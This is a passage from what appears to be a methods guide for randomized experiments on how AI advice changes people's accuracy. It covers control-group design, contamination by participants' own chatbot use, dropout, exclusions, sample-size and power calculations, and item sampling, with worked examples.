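On the 27 unambiguous images, the two answer keys give almost the same result. Most of the benefit came from the 23 images the panel could not classify, where the AI moved students towards the collection's label. This improved their answers only if the label was right, and we cannot tell from the panel's grades whether it was.

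The AI may still have been useful. The 95% interval for the 27 unambiguous images runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the benefit found on all 50. The panel's key isn't clearly better. Before discussing the images, the panel members agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on the five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The new key also changed which advice was wrong. The AI was wrong on only six of the 27 unambiguous images, and it missed disease in all six. The panel moved five images from healthy to diseased. The AI had called three of them diseased, so 101 answers that agreed with it were reclassified from following bad advice to following good advice. It had called the other two healthy, so 51 answers that agreed with it were reclassified from following good advice to following bad advice.

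It is safer to have experts check the key before the experiment, without seeing the AI's output. If the experts disagree about an item, researchers can drop it or analyse it separately, as long as they decide which in advance. Researchers should also check that the format doesn't give the answer away. In one set of science questions used in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the correct answer was always the first option. According to the paper, this probably didn't affect the results much, but anyone who noticed the pattern could have answered correctly with or without the AI.

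### Items that leave room for the advice to matter

If everyone gets an AI-right item right alone, there are no errors to correct, and the item can only pull *G* towards zero or below. Similarly, an AI-wrong item that nobody gets right alone cannot contribute an induced error. The AI can also be too accurate for an experiment. In one study, it answered 98.3% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the researchers excluded the set from their main analysis. At that accuracy, 300 items would include only about five AI-wrong ones.

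For experiments with separate groups, *Beyond AI advice* accounts for the room for change on each item by dividing the change in agreement with the AI by the share of the control group that disagreed with it. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI and only 10% of aided people do, agreement has risen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. If the whole control group already agrees with the AI, the method sets the rate to zero. This lowers the average, because the item counts as if everyone had resisted the advice when nobody needed persuading. Leaving such items out of the acceptance rate would be more sensible. *G* and *L* don't need a special rule, because an item on which nothing changes counts as no change.

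Testing items on other people beforehand shows which ones leave room for AI advice to change accuracy. Researchers should not use the unaided arm for this. If they dropped the items on which that arm happened to do badly, its average on the rest would be too high, making *G* too small and *L* too large. The people in this pretest should have about as much practice as the real participants. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers after the workers had gained experience, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

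Removing easy and impossible items limits the results to the items that remain. If people mostly ask an AI things they already know, an experiment without such questions will exaggerate how much the AI's advice changes their answers.

### The share and order of AI errors

An experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time provides plenty of AI-wrong items, while rarer errors require a larger sample, as the section on sample size explains. But people rely less on an aid that often fails, so an experiment with unusually many errors will probably understate both *G* and *L* for a more accurate AI. Baltay and colleagues chose an AI that was right 70% of the time because they thought a near-perfect one would make too few mistakes to study and people would probably reject a very poor one.

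Whether the errors fall on easy or hard tasks seems to matter less. Anthis and colleagues expected people to lose more confidence in the AI after it failed to draw simple diagrams than after it failed on complex ones. The average bids to use it were $0.23 after the simple failures and $0.25 after the complex ones, a difference that chance could explain.

The order of errors may matter more. Someone who notices an AI mistake on the second item may distrust its correct advice on the next ten. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) offers some evidence of this from tasks in which people learned the outcomes. After the AI had misled them, they trusted it less on the next task and made larger errors. The analysis was exploratory, and whether the AI misled someone depended partly on how much that person had trusted it, so the later decline may have other causes.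 The effect is probably weaker if people never learn which answers were right, because they have less chance to notice a mistake.

Shuffling the items separately for each person spreads the AI's errors evenly across early and late positions. The Spanish experiment on criminal cases always put the wrong assessment third, so the harm it measured may partly reflect the trust people had built up by then. Shuffling also lets researchers check whether *G* falls after people encounter an error. The unaided arm needs the same shuffling so that practice and fatigue affect both arms alike.

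## What each group receives, and keeping the control group free of AI

The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures the effect of AI advice only if nothing else differs between them. Researchers have to decide what people in the control group may use, keep everything else the same for both groups, and prevent the control group from getting AI advice some other way.

### What "unaided" means

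People in the unaided arm work without AI advice. Researchers can give them no other help, the reference material they would normally use, or web search.

What the control arm receives determines what the comparison measures. An arm with no help shows how the advice changes what people can do from memory. If doctors normally have a textbook, an arm with the textbook shows how the advice would change their actual work. An arm with web search shows whether the AI adds anything to what people can already look up. If both arms in the Canberra example could search the web, nearly everyone in the arm without AI would find the right answer, and some of the people who read "Sydney" would check it. The net loss could then be larger or smaller than 25 points, depending on how many of them checked.

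Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running experiments on how AI access changes human performance. Some of their control groups had basic internet search, while others had human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a trial of Copilot always compares it with some earlier tool. The experts wanted researchers to state which tool or way of working the AI replaces.

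Researchers must also decide whether the AI arm keeps the same resources as the control arm. If both arms have web search, the experiment estimates the effect of adding AI to search, but if only the control arm has it, the experiment compares AI with search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with the internet alone and others with chatbots as well. The people with chatbots searched the internet less, so they probably got some information from the chatbots that they would otherwise have found online.

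Help from staff can also affect the control group's results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos in which experts assisted anyone who got stuck. Most people without AI completed most of the procedure, but the researchers warn against taking this as the ground truth because some of those people had help.

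### Keeping everything else equal

In the earlier example, *G* is 10 points, *L* is 25 and the break-even accuracy is 71%. Suppose the researchers pay only the AI arm a bonus for correct answers, and the extra effort adds 3 points to its accuracy on every item. *G* becomes 13, *L* becomes 22 and the break-even accuracy falls to 63%. The bonus makes the advice look more helpful and less harmful than it is. Easier items, clearer instructions or more time for one arm would distort the results similarly.

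Such a difference is easy to create by accident. A warning that the AI may be wrong also prompts people to be careful, so the unaided arm should get an equally strong request to take care. Time limits are harder to handle because reading advice takes time, which leaves the AI arm less time to think under a tight limit. That is a real drawback of the advice in a busy clinic, but if the eventual users will have no deadline, the limit should be generous enough that few people in either arm reach it.

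*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends giving the control group the same screen layout with the AI features disabled. It tells researchers to specify and justify the control condition, which may be no tool, a placebo interface, another tool or standard practice. It also warns against bundling AI with extra training. Hong and colleagues avoided that problem by giving everyone the same four-hour course on using chatbots before assigning them to groups.

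Motivation is harder to match, because people can see whether they have an AI. Control participants who know that others have one may give up, which raises *G* and lowers *L* just as the bonus did, or try harder to prove they can manage without it, which has the opposite effect. In a short online experiment, researchers can wait until the end to mention that other people had AI. Hong and colleagues could not hide the difference for eight weeks, and their control group became more convinced over time that chatbots would have helped. Asking both groups about effort is a partial check, and in that trial their answers were similar.

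### Showing the advice or offering it

Researchers can display the advice next to every item, so that people see it whether they want it or not, as with a cockpit alarm or a marking on an X-ray. Alternatively, they can let people ask for advice, as with a chatbot. The experiment then estimates the effect of having access to the advice, including people's decisions about when to use it.

If people open the advice on 40% of AI-right items and it raises their accuracy on the items they open by 25 points, *G* is 10 points. Displaying the advice on every item might not raise *G* to 25 points, because people often leave advice unopened when they already know the answer, and correct advice would add little on those items. Wrong advice could still make them doubt that answer. Displayed advice may therefore have a much larger *L* than optional advice but only a slightly larger *G*, although an experiment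 would have to confirm this for any particular task.

When advice is optional, researchers should record who opened it and on which items. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, total chatbot use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure chatbot text. The section on analysis explains how to handle people who never consult the AI.

### When to add a third arm

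A third arm can help explain why the advice has an effect, though it doesn't replace the unaided arm. People in it might see the same advice, labelled as coming from a person. If *G* and *L* are the same under both labels, people are responding to the content of the advice. If they differ, people are also responding to the belief that it came from an AI.

Saying that a person wrote an AI's answer is deception, so researchers need an ethics board's approval and must tell participants the truth afterwards. They could avoid the deception by finding someone who actually gave the same answer for the same reasons. A third arm can also serve as a second control group, so that, for example, one control group has web search and the other has no help. But a third arm takes participants away from the main comparison, so it is worth adding only if the extra question it answers matters.

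### How AI reaches the control group

*Contamination* occurs when people in the unaided arm get help from AI. They may open a chatbot or use a search engine that shows an AI-written summary above the results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how AI developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, discusses both routes. The standard covers tests of the AI alone, but an appendix offers preliminary guidance on experiments with people. It notes that researchers sometimes define the control condition as "2023 level online resources" to keep AI out. The internet of 2023 is hard to recreate, because search engines now include AI and websites contain text written by it. The appendix suggests blocking some search engines or websites. It also warns that participants may use chatbots "after hours", and asks researchers to monitor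 such breaches and report what they did to prevent them.

Researchers can write the search results themselves instead of using a live search engine. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) used twelve mock results for each of four health topics, including raw milk and water fluoridation. A control group given a page of such results could look things up without seeing AI summaries.

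Researchers can restrict access to AI more tightly in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones, used firewalls to block chatbots and AI search summaries, and blocked email and messaging. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

Participants who know each other are also a risk, because they can pass on AI advice. The Los Alamos researchers kept their participants apart for this reason.

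### How often online participants use chatbots

Most online experiments have no firewall, so researchers have to rely on participants not to use their own chatbots. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often participants use them anyway. Among workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, 11.3% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help with a study at least once. A method that hides each person's answer put the share at 14.2%, which was not significantly different.

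The researchers also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records. Although 68.4% of these people had used ChatGPT on at least one study, the group had used it for only 1% of its 712,930 submissions. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

An experiment with factual questions could easily have a higher rate of AI use, because the 1% is an average over all kinds of studies, including opinion surveys with no correct answers to look up. About half of the assisted submissions involved help with knowledge or reasoning, and assistance was more common in studies that paid more. The 1% may also be too low because the researchers couldn't see the use of other chatbots, which many of these people used. But they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use it on studies more than other people do, and this would raise the estimate. Earlier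 estimates, mostly from single studies, range from 0% to 35%.

The choice of platform may matter more than anything else. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their checks flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants for chatbot use and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small and the checks imperfect, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap that large.

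### What contamination does to the results

Return to the example in which *G* is 10 and *L* is 25, and suppose 20% of the unaided arm secretly gets the same advice and responds to it as the AI arm does. On AI-right items, 80% of that arm still scores 60% and the other 20% scores 70%, which averages 62%. The AI arm scores 70%, so the true 10-point gain appears as 8 points. In general, if a share *c* of the control group is contaminated in this way:

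Apparent effect = (1 − *c*) × true effect

A 10-point effect would appear as 9.9 points at the 1% rate on Prolific, and as 6.5 points at a 35% rate. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation that fits the formula. In it, 10% assistance shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

The net loss shrinks in the same proportion, so the break-even accuracy doesn't change. But people in the unaided arm who use their own chatbot may get better advice than the experiment provides, especially if the researchers invented the AI's errors or used an old model. The last row of the table assumes that 20% of the unaided arm uses such a chatbot and that those people score 90% on every item.

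| Unaided arm | *G* | *L* | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 10 | 25 | 71% |
| 20% get the same advice | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 20% use a better chatbot | 4 | 31 | 89% |

The better chatbot also raises the control group's accuracy on items where the AI advice is wrong, so the advice looks more harmful than it is. Contamination therefore doesn't always shrink an experiment's estimates. Another simulation cited by Sehgal and colleagues found that chatbot use would inflate a result.

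### Finding contamination

Researchers who collect written answers often recognize AI by its style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text online reported seeing AI-generated responses, and AI-like writing was the most common sign. Multiple-choice answers have no writing style to recognize, and Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended questions.

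*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording what participants actually do, with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. Researchers can also ask participants at the end whether they used a chatbot, and promise that the answer won't affect payment. They should ask what participants used it for, because translating the instructions, for example, does little damage to a control group. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes uses ranging from such translation to letting an AI agent complete the whole study.

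A few planted questions can also help estimate how many people in the control group used AI. Suppose 5% of people in a supervised pretest can answer a very obscure question, compared with 95% of people using a chatbot. If 14% of the control group answers it correctly, about 10% probably had help, because (14 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 0.1. People are more tempted to cheat on a question they can't answer, so the rate on ordinary questions is likely to be lower.

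Removing people from the unaided arm because they admit using a chatbot could make that arm unfairly strong. People who look for help may be less knowledgeable than the rest, and similar people would remain in the AI arm. The 2026 guidelines therefore recommend a *comparison by assignment* as the main analysis, which compares everyone assigned to each arm, whatever they used. Researchers can then repeat the analysis without the admitted users, as Hong and colleagues did. By their own account, the guidelines have not been systematically tested, but this recommendation comes from long practice in medical trials.

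### Dropout and exclusions

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people leave. Suppose half of the participants score 80% without AI and the other half 40%, for an average of 60%. If two in five of the weaker half of the control group quit because they find the task discouraging without AI, those who remain in that group average 65%. *G* then appears as 5 points instead of 10, and *L* as 30 instead of 25. The 2026 guidelines give a similar example and say that it inflates the apparent effect of AI, but it inflates only the apparent harm and makes the benefit look smaller.

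To check whether dropout has biased the comparison, researchers can compare how many people left each group and the practice scores of those who stayed. They can also calculate how much the missing people could change the results. If 5% of a group leaves, counting all the missing answers as wrong and then as right gives a range of 5 percentage points for the group's accuracy.

In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the control group and 13 from the chatbot group. The main analysis included them and counted unfinished tasks as failures. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Although dropout was almost equal in the two groups, the choice of whom to count determined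 whether the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Participants who stay in an experiment can still avoid particular tasks. *Cyborg evals*, a post about measuring AI-assisted work, quotes a survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Of the developers METR surveyed in its own research, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those are the tasks where AI helps most, an experiment that leaves them out will understate AI's benefit. Requiring everyone to answer every item on a fixed list prevents this.

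Researchers can distort the comparison even more by excluding people for poor performance after the experiment has begun. Suppose correct advice raises the accuracy of the weaker half of participants from 40% to 60% and leaves the stronger half at 80%. The AI arm averages 70% and the unaided arm 60%, a gain of 10 points. A rule that excludes anyone who scores below 50% would remove the weaker half of the unaided arm and nobody from the AI arm. The unaided average would rise to 80%, and the AI would appear to lower accuracy by 10 points.

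Excluding people for responding too fast can cause the same problem. People who copy the AI's answer respond quickly, so this rule removes those who rely on it most. Testing attention and ability before assignment, using questions without AI, is safer. If researchers need to exclude people later, they should fix the rules in advance, report how many people each rule removed from each arm, and show the results with and without the exclusions. This problem with exclusions arises in a tissue-classification study described in a later section.

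### When the AI changes during the study

An AI company can update a chatbot without telling its users. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing more requests. An update can also make an experiment's labels for right and wrong advice out of date, because the AI may now get an item right that it got wrong a month earlier.

Pre-generated advice can't change in this way. With a live chatbot, researchers should ask the company for a fixed version, record its name, and give it the same test questions at the beginning and end. In a long trial they may prefer to let the AI improve, as Hong and colleagues did when new models came out on days 28 and 35. The result then describes the effect of access to a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

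Both arms should run over the same dates. An unaided arm from last year's experiment is not a good substitute for a new one, because search engines and the chatbots that people secretly consult change over time.

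## How many people and items the comparison needs

An experiment needs more people when the AI is wrong less often, because each participant then gives fewer answers that can show a net loss. Suppose every participant answers 20 items, and people without AI get 60% of them right. Detecting a loss of 5 percentage points takes about 842 people in each arm if the AI is wrong on two of the items, but about 291 if it is wrong on ten. These figures apply only to the items in the experiment. Estimating the harm of the AI's errors in general also requires many different items that the AI gets wrong, and adding people can't make up for having too few of those items.

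### Answers needed in each arm

Two groups nearly always differ a little by chance. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. An experiment's *power* is its probability of finding a significant difference when there is a real effect of a given size. Guidelines from the Wharton business school (2021) describe 80% as a common benchmark, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

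For 80% power at the 5% level:

Answers per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

*p*₀ is accuracy in the unaided arm and *p*₁ is accuracy in the AI arm, both on the same kind of item. The square brackets contain the chance variation in single answers, with one term for each arm. This variation is greatest when accuracy is 50% and disappears at 0% or 100%. The denominator is the effect squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many answers.

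The 7.85 comes from the significance level and the power. An estimate's *standard error* is the typical size of its chance error. To be significant at the 5% level, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to reach that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Squaring the sum of the two unrounded numbers gives 7.85.

If accuracy falls 5 points, from 60% to 55%, the brackets contain 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,531 answers per arm.

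### Several answers from each person

If each person answered only one AI-wrong item, each arm would need 1,531 people. Ten answers from one person are worth less than ten answers from ten people, because someone who knows the subject will tend to get most of them right. The correlation between two answers from the same person, ρ, measures this resemblance. At 0, a second answer is worth as much as an answer from somebody new, and at 1 it adds nothing. With *m* answers per person, the number of answers must grow by the *design effect*:

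Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

People per arm = answers per arm × design effect / *m*

Only the answers in the comparison count towards *m*, so for the net loss, *m* is the number of AI-wrong items each person answers, not the full 20. With ρ at 0.1 and two AI-wrong items, the design effect is 1.1, and 1,531 × 1.1 / 2 is about 842 people. With ten AI-wrong items, the design effect is 1.9, which gives 291 people. The table shows the number of people needed in each arm.

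| AI-wrong items out of 20 | 5-point loss | 15-point loss | 5-point gain on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 842 | 94 | 220 |
| 5 | 429 | 48 | 235 |
| 10 | 291 | 32 | 279 |

When the AI errs on 10% of items, detecting a loss takes nearly four times as many people as detecting a gain of the same size, so the sample size depends on the loss. Researchers who recruited only the 220 people per arm needed to detect the gain would have about a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point loss. Finding no significant harm would then be very weak evidence that the AI caused no harm.

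Giving each person more AI-wrong items has diminishing returns. With ρ at 0.1, the comparison would need 153 people per arm even if each person got an unlimited number of these items, because people differ and a small group may happen to be unusually good or bad.

Researchers rarely know ρ in advance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with clinicians, checked its target of 250 participants against correlations from 0.1 to 0.4. Across that range, the target gave more than 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.8 or more. An odds ratio of 1.8 would be a rise in accuracy from 60% to about 73%, for example. At a correlation of 0.4, the example above would need 1,072 people per arm with two AI-wrong items and 704 with ten.

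High values of ρ are plausible in the AI arm because some people follow advice much more than others. Suppose a quarter of participants always copy the AI, and the rest ignore it and get 60% right. Accuracy on items the AI gets wrong falls from 60% to 45%. Even if everybody is equally able, the correlation between one person's answers to those items is about 0.27. A pilot with the actual advice therefore gives a better estimate of ρ than a test of unaided people. The 2026 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend that researchers report such correlations when a design produces clustered answers, which would help later teams plan their studies.

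### Choosing the effect to look for

Researchers should plan for the smallest effect that would matter to them. If they expect a 15-point loss and recruit 94 people per arm, but the true loss is 5 points, they have only about a 15% chance of a significant result. The observed loss would have to be at least 10.5 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true loss.

Published effects can be too large for this reason. According to the 2026 guidelines, effects in replications of social and behavioural research are typically less than half the size of the original estimates. Someone who plans around a published loss of 15 points would recruit 94 people per arm, but would need about 376 if the real loss is 7.5 points.

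Even an adequate sample leaves a wide confidence interval. With the planned 842 people, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. If the estimate equaled the true 5-point loss, the interval would run from 1.5 to 8.5 points. This result would be enough to show some harm, but probably not enough to tell whether an AI is close to its break-even accuracy.

Researchers should also recruit more people than they need to analyse. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, excluded participants who failed attention checks or repeatedly left the browser tab. Their first study, on fraudulent emails, kept 363 of 401 people, and their second, on identifying birds, kept 342 of 551. Finishing with 842 people per arm would mean recruiting about 930 at the first rate and 1,356 at the second. If contamination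 shrinks the apparent effect by a fifth, as in the earlier example, detecting the effect takes about 56% more people.

### Why more people cannot replace more items

If an AI says the capital of Australia is Sydney, testing a million people on that question would measure the harm of that error almost perfectly. It would reveal little about the harm of the AI's other errors, because wrong answers vary widely in how many people they fool. If the questions the AI gets wrong in an experiment are a sample of its errors, the estimated loss depends partly on which errors the researchers happened to choose.

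The standard error from variation between items is the standard deviation of the effect across items divided by the square root of the number of items. If the loss has a standard deviation of 15 points across items, two items on which the AI is wrong give a standard error of 15/√2, or 10.6 points, and ten give 4.7 points, however many people take part.

The assumed standard deviation of 15 points is reasonable. In the flight simulator, the net losses on silent and misleading events differed by about 28 points. That difference alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points, even if all events of the same kind had the same net loss.

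Westfall, Kenny and Judd addressed this problem in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*. They point out that conventional power calculations don't treat the items people respond to as a source of random variation. A later review, by Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, gives standard errors for many designs, including one in which each person belongs to a single arm and both arms answer the same items. In simplified form:

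(Standard error)² = *A* / (people × items) + *B* / people + *C* / items

*A* is the noise in single answers, *B* reflects differences between people, and *C* reflects how much the effect of the advice differs between items. Adding people reduces the first two terms but not the third. With 842 people per arm and two items on which the AI is wrong, the third term makes up about 97% of the total.

A fixed set of items therefore limits the power an experiment can reach. If the AI's errors cause an average loss of 5 points, with the same variation between items, power can't exceed about 8% with two items the AI gets wrong, or 18% with ten. Judd and colleagues think many researchers assume that enough participants will always ensure adequate power. They cite a review of one research field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets (the people, faces or words that participants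 respond to).

The best remedy is to give different people different items. Each participant could still answer two AI-wrong items, but from a pool of 200 instead of the same two. Judd and colleagues show that, if each person gives the same number of answers, giving everyone different items is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. When that would take too many items, they suggest dividing people into groups and giving each group a separate set. Three groups with 15 different items each would cover 45 items without adding to anyone's work. Every set should go to both arms, so that differences in difficulty don't add noise to the comparison.

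With a pool of 200 items the AI gets wrong, a study with about 1,300 people per arm would have 80% power to detect an average loss of 5 points across the AI's errors. With fewer than about 71 such items, no number of people would give the study that much power. If an AI is right 90% of the time, finding 200 natural errors takes about 2,000 items with known answers, but participants don't have to see the other 1,800.

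The study of fraudulent emails by Bogani and colleagues illustrates both limits. It had about 91 people in each of four groups, and each person classified ten emails, two of which the AI had misclassified. By the formulas above, that is roughly enough to detect a 15-point loss. But the emails the AI misclassified came from a pool of only six. On those emails, people who saw the AI's verdict with the features behind it were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons).

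The study's statistical model allowed some emails to be harder than others, but it assumed that the choice of interface changed the odds of a right answer equally on every email. If the 13-point advantage varied between emails with a standard deviation of 15 points, testing only six emails would leave a standard error of at least 6.1 points. The 95% interval would then run from about 1 to 25 points, however many people took part. The study therefore provides decent evidence about those six emails but much weaker evidence about the AI's errors in general.

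Researchers can ignore the third term if they limit their conclusions to the items they tested. They can also shrink it by choosing similar items, but Judd and colleagues note that the result then no longer applies to more varied ones.

### Adding AI errors and reweighting the result

Researchers can run the AI on a large pool of items, then deliberately include more of those it got wrong than its error rate would produce. Bogani and colleagues used an AI for emails that was 92.3% accurate in testing. At that rate, people would have seen an average of fewer than one email in ten that the AI got wrong, but the researchers fixed the number at two.

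The raw overall accuracy from such an experiment is misleading, but researchers can correct it by putting the AI's real accuracy into the earlier formula for the overall change. In the example where *G* is 10 points and *L* is 25, an AI that is right 90% of the time raises overall accuracy by 6.5 points. An experiment where the AI was wrong on half the items would show a loss of 7.5 points before reweighting.

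Reweighting makes the overall figure less precise, because the AI-wrong answers, though plentiful, count for only a tenth of it. In the running example, increasing the AI-wrong items from two to ten out of 20 means that measuring the overall change with the same precision takes about 20% more people, but detecting the net loss takes almost two-thirds fewer. That is worthwhile for anyone studying induced errors, although people may rely less on an AI that they see fail half the time. With five AI-wrong items, the AI looks more reliable, but detecting the net loss takes more people than with ten.

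### Dividing people between arms

With two arms, an equal split usually needs the fewest people. A 2:1 split needs 12.5% more in total for the same precision, so the 1,684 people in the running example (two arms of 842) become about 1,895. A 3:1 split needs 33% more. The reasoning experiment analysed in the next section used a 2:1 split. The increase for that split is modest, but researchers should have a reason for choosing it, such as wanting to compare people within the larger arm.

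An unaided arm that is compared with several AI arms should be larger than each of them, because chance variation in its results affects every comparison. The most efficient ratio of its size to that of each AI arm is the square root of the number of AI arms. With two AI arms, the unaided arm should be about 1.4 times the size of each, and with four it should be twice the size.

### Comparing the losses from two interfaces

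Suppose that on items the AI gets wrong, people answer 60% correctly without AI, 50% with interface A and 55% with interface B. The net losses are 10 and 5 points, so they differ by 5 points. This is also the difference in accuracy between the two AI arms, because both losses are measured from the same 60%. Detecting it takes about as many people per arm as detecting a 5-point loss. The unaided arm is still necessary to show that either interface does harm.

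Comparing two interfaces is difficult because one is usually only a little better than the other. If their losses were 5 and 2.5 points, and each person saw two items on which the AI was wrong, detecting the difference would take about 3,400 people in each AI arm.

The comparison needs more people if a condition also changes how people perform without AI. A bonus for correct answers, for example, might make unaided people more careful. Each level of the bonus then needs its own unaided arm, and the researchers have to compare two differences instead of two averages. This doubles the variance, so each arm must be twice as large. With four arms instead of two, the total is four times as large, which matches the rule of thumb in the 2026 guidelines for testing whether one factor alters the effect of another. For a 5-point difference in the running example, the total is about 6,700 people.

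*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that raising the stakes changed the effect of AI advice on correct answers by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. The 95% interval runs from −3.8 to 6.8 points, so higher stakes may have shifted the effect by several points in either direction. An experiment with that standard error has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 7.6 points.

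### A stricter significance level

The 2026 guidelines recommend that researchers use a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the causal effects of AI, and plan their sample sizes accordingly. They argue that early studies can set precedents in a young field, where researchers have many choices in analysing their data. They allow a looser standard for direct replications and for preregistered experiments with more than 1,000 people per group.

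At a significance level of 0.005, the 7.85 in the formula becomes 13.31, so an experiment needs about 70% more answers. The required number of people rises from 842 to about 1,428, or from 291 to 493. If researchers recruit only enough people for the 0.05 level and then test at 0.005, their experiment has only 50% power.

The case for the stricter level is strongest when most of the hypotheses being tested are false. Suppose that only ten in every 100 are true. Experiments with 80% power detect eight of them. At the 0.05 level, they also produce 4.5 false findings among the other 90, so more than a third of all positive findings are false. At the 0.005 level, with the same power, they produce 0.45 false findings, or about 5% of all positive findings.

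Wrong advice can plausibly cause harm, because some people nearly always follow an adviser they have reason to trust. The size of the net loss is therefore usually more in doubt than its existence. Missing a real harm can also be worse than reporting a false one. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) responded to an earlier proposal for the 0.005 level and argued that researchers should choose and justify their own. That seems the better approach here. A strict level suits a surprising claim, such as that correct advice makes people less accurate, but for a routine estimate of *L*, a narrow interval matters more than a particular threshold.

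The guidelines also suggest planning for a standardized effect, *d*, of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks. This is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, and the standard deviation of an accuracy score depends on the number of items. In the running example, a *d* of 0.3 is about 15 percentage points if the outcome is a single answer, 11 if it is a score on two items, and 6 if it is a score on ten. Planning for an effect in percentage points avoids this ambiguity.

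Romero-Severson and colleagues reject this approach for studies of practical laboratory skill. They argue that people and conditions vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that researchers would learn more from detailed records of how people use the AI and where they go wrong. In their ten-person pilot, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if the true rates were 60% and 20%, detecting the difference would take about 20 people per arm. Close observation can explain why someone followed a bad instruction, but estimating *G* or *L* still requires an adequate sample.

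### Why testing each person both ways needs fewer people

Some of the difference between separate groups may arise because one group has more capable people. If each person answers some items alone and others with AI, that person's general ability affects both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

In the running example with ten AI-wrong items, each person could answer five randomly assigned items alone and the other five with AI. Detecting a 5-point loss would take about 276 people in total, compared with 582 in two separate arms. With only two AI-wrong items, the reduction is proportionally smaller, from 1,684 to 1,378. These figures assume that wrong advice affects everyone about equally. The reduction shrinks as people differ more in how they respond to wrong advice.

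An ask-first design can reduce the number of answers needed much further, because each person answers the same item twice. Suppose wrong advice turns five answers in every 100 from right to wrong and changes nothing else. Detecting that loss would take about 149 pairs of answers, before adjusting for several answers coming from the same person. Separate arms would need 3,062 single answers. If the advice instead turned eight answers wrong and three right, the net loss would be the same, but the ask-first design would need about 338 pairs.

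Testing the same people with and without AI reduces the number of participants needed, but the first task can affect the second. Judd and colleagues warn of order effects, carryover from one condition to the other, and participants guessing the study's purpose. In the sepsis experiment, each clinician decided four cases, three with AI advice and one, chosen at random, without it. This gave the researchers unaided decisions from the same clinicians, but seeing the AI's advice on earlier cases might have changed how a clinician approached the unaided one.

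Researchers can recover part of the saving without showing the control group any advice by giving everyone a short test without AI before assignment and adjusting the final scores for it. If the test has ten similar questions and ρ is 0.1, the number of people needed with ten AI-wrong items falls from 291 to about 210. With only two AI-wrong items, the reduction is proportionally smaller, from 842 to about 761, because a score on two items is mostly chance, which a test of ability can't predict.

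## Analysing the answers: a 2026 reasoning experiment worked through

Access to a chatbot raised people's accuracy on reasoning problems by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong, according to the first of three experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The experiment had a control group without AI, so readers can calculate *G* and *L* from the published figures. But the odds ratios, standard errors and rates of chatbot use are easy to misread.

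### The design and the main result

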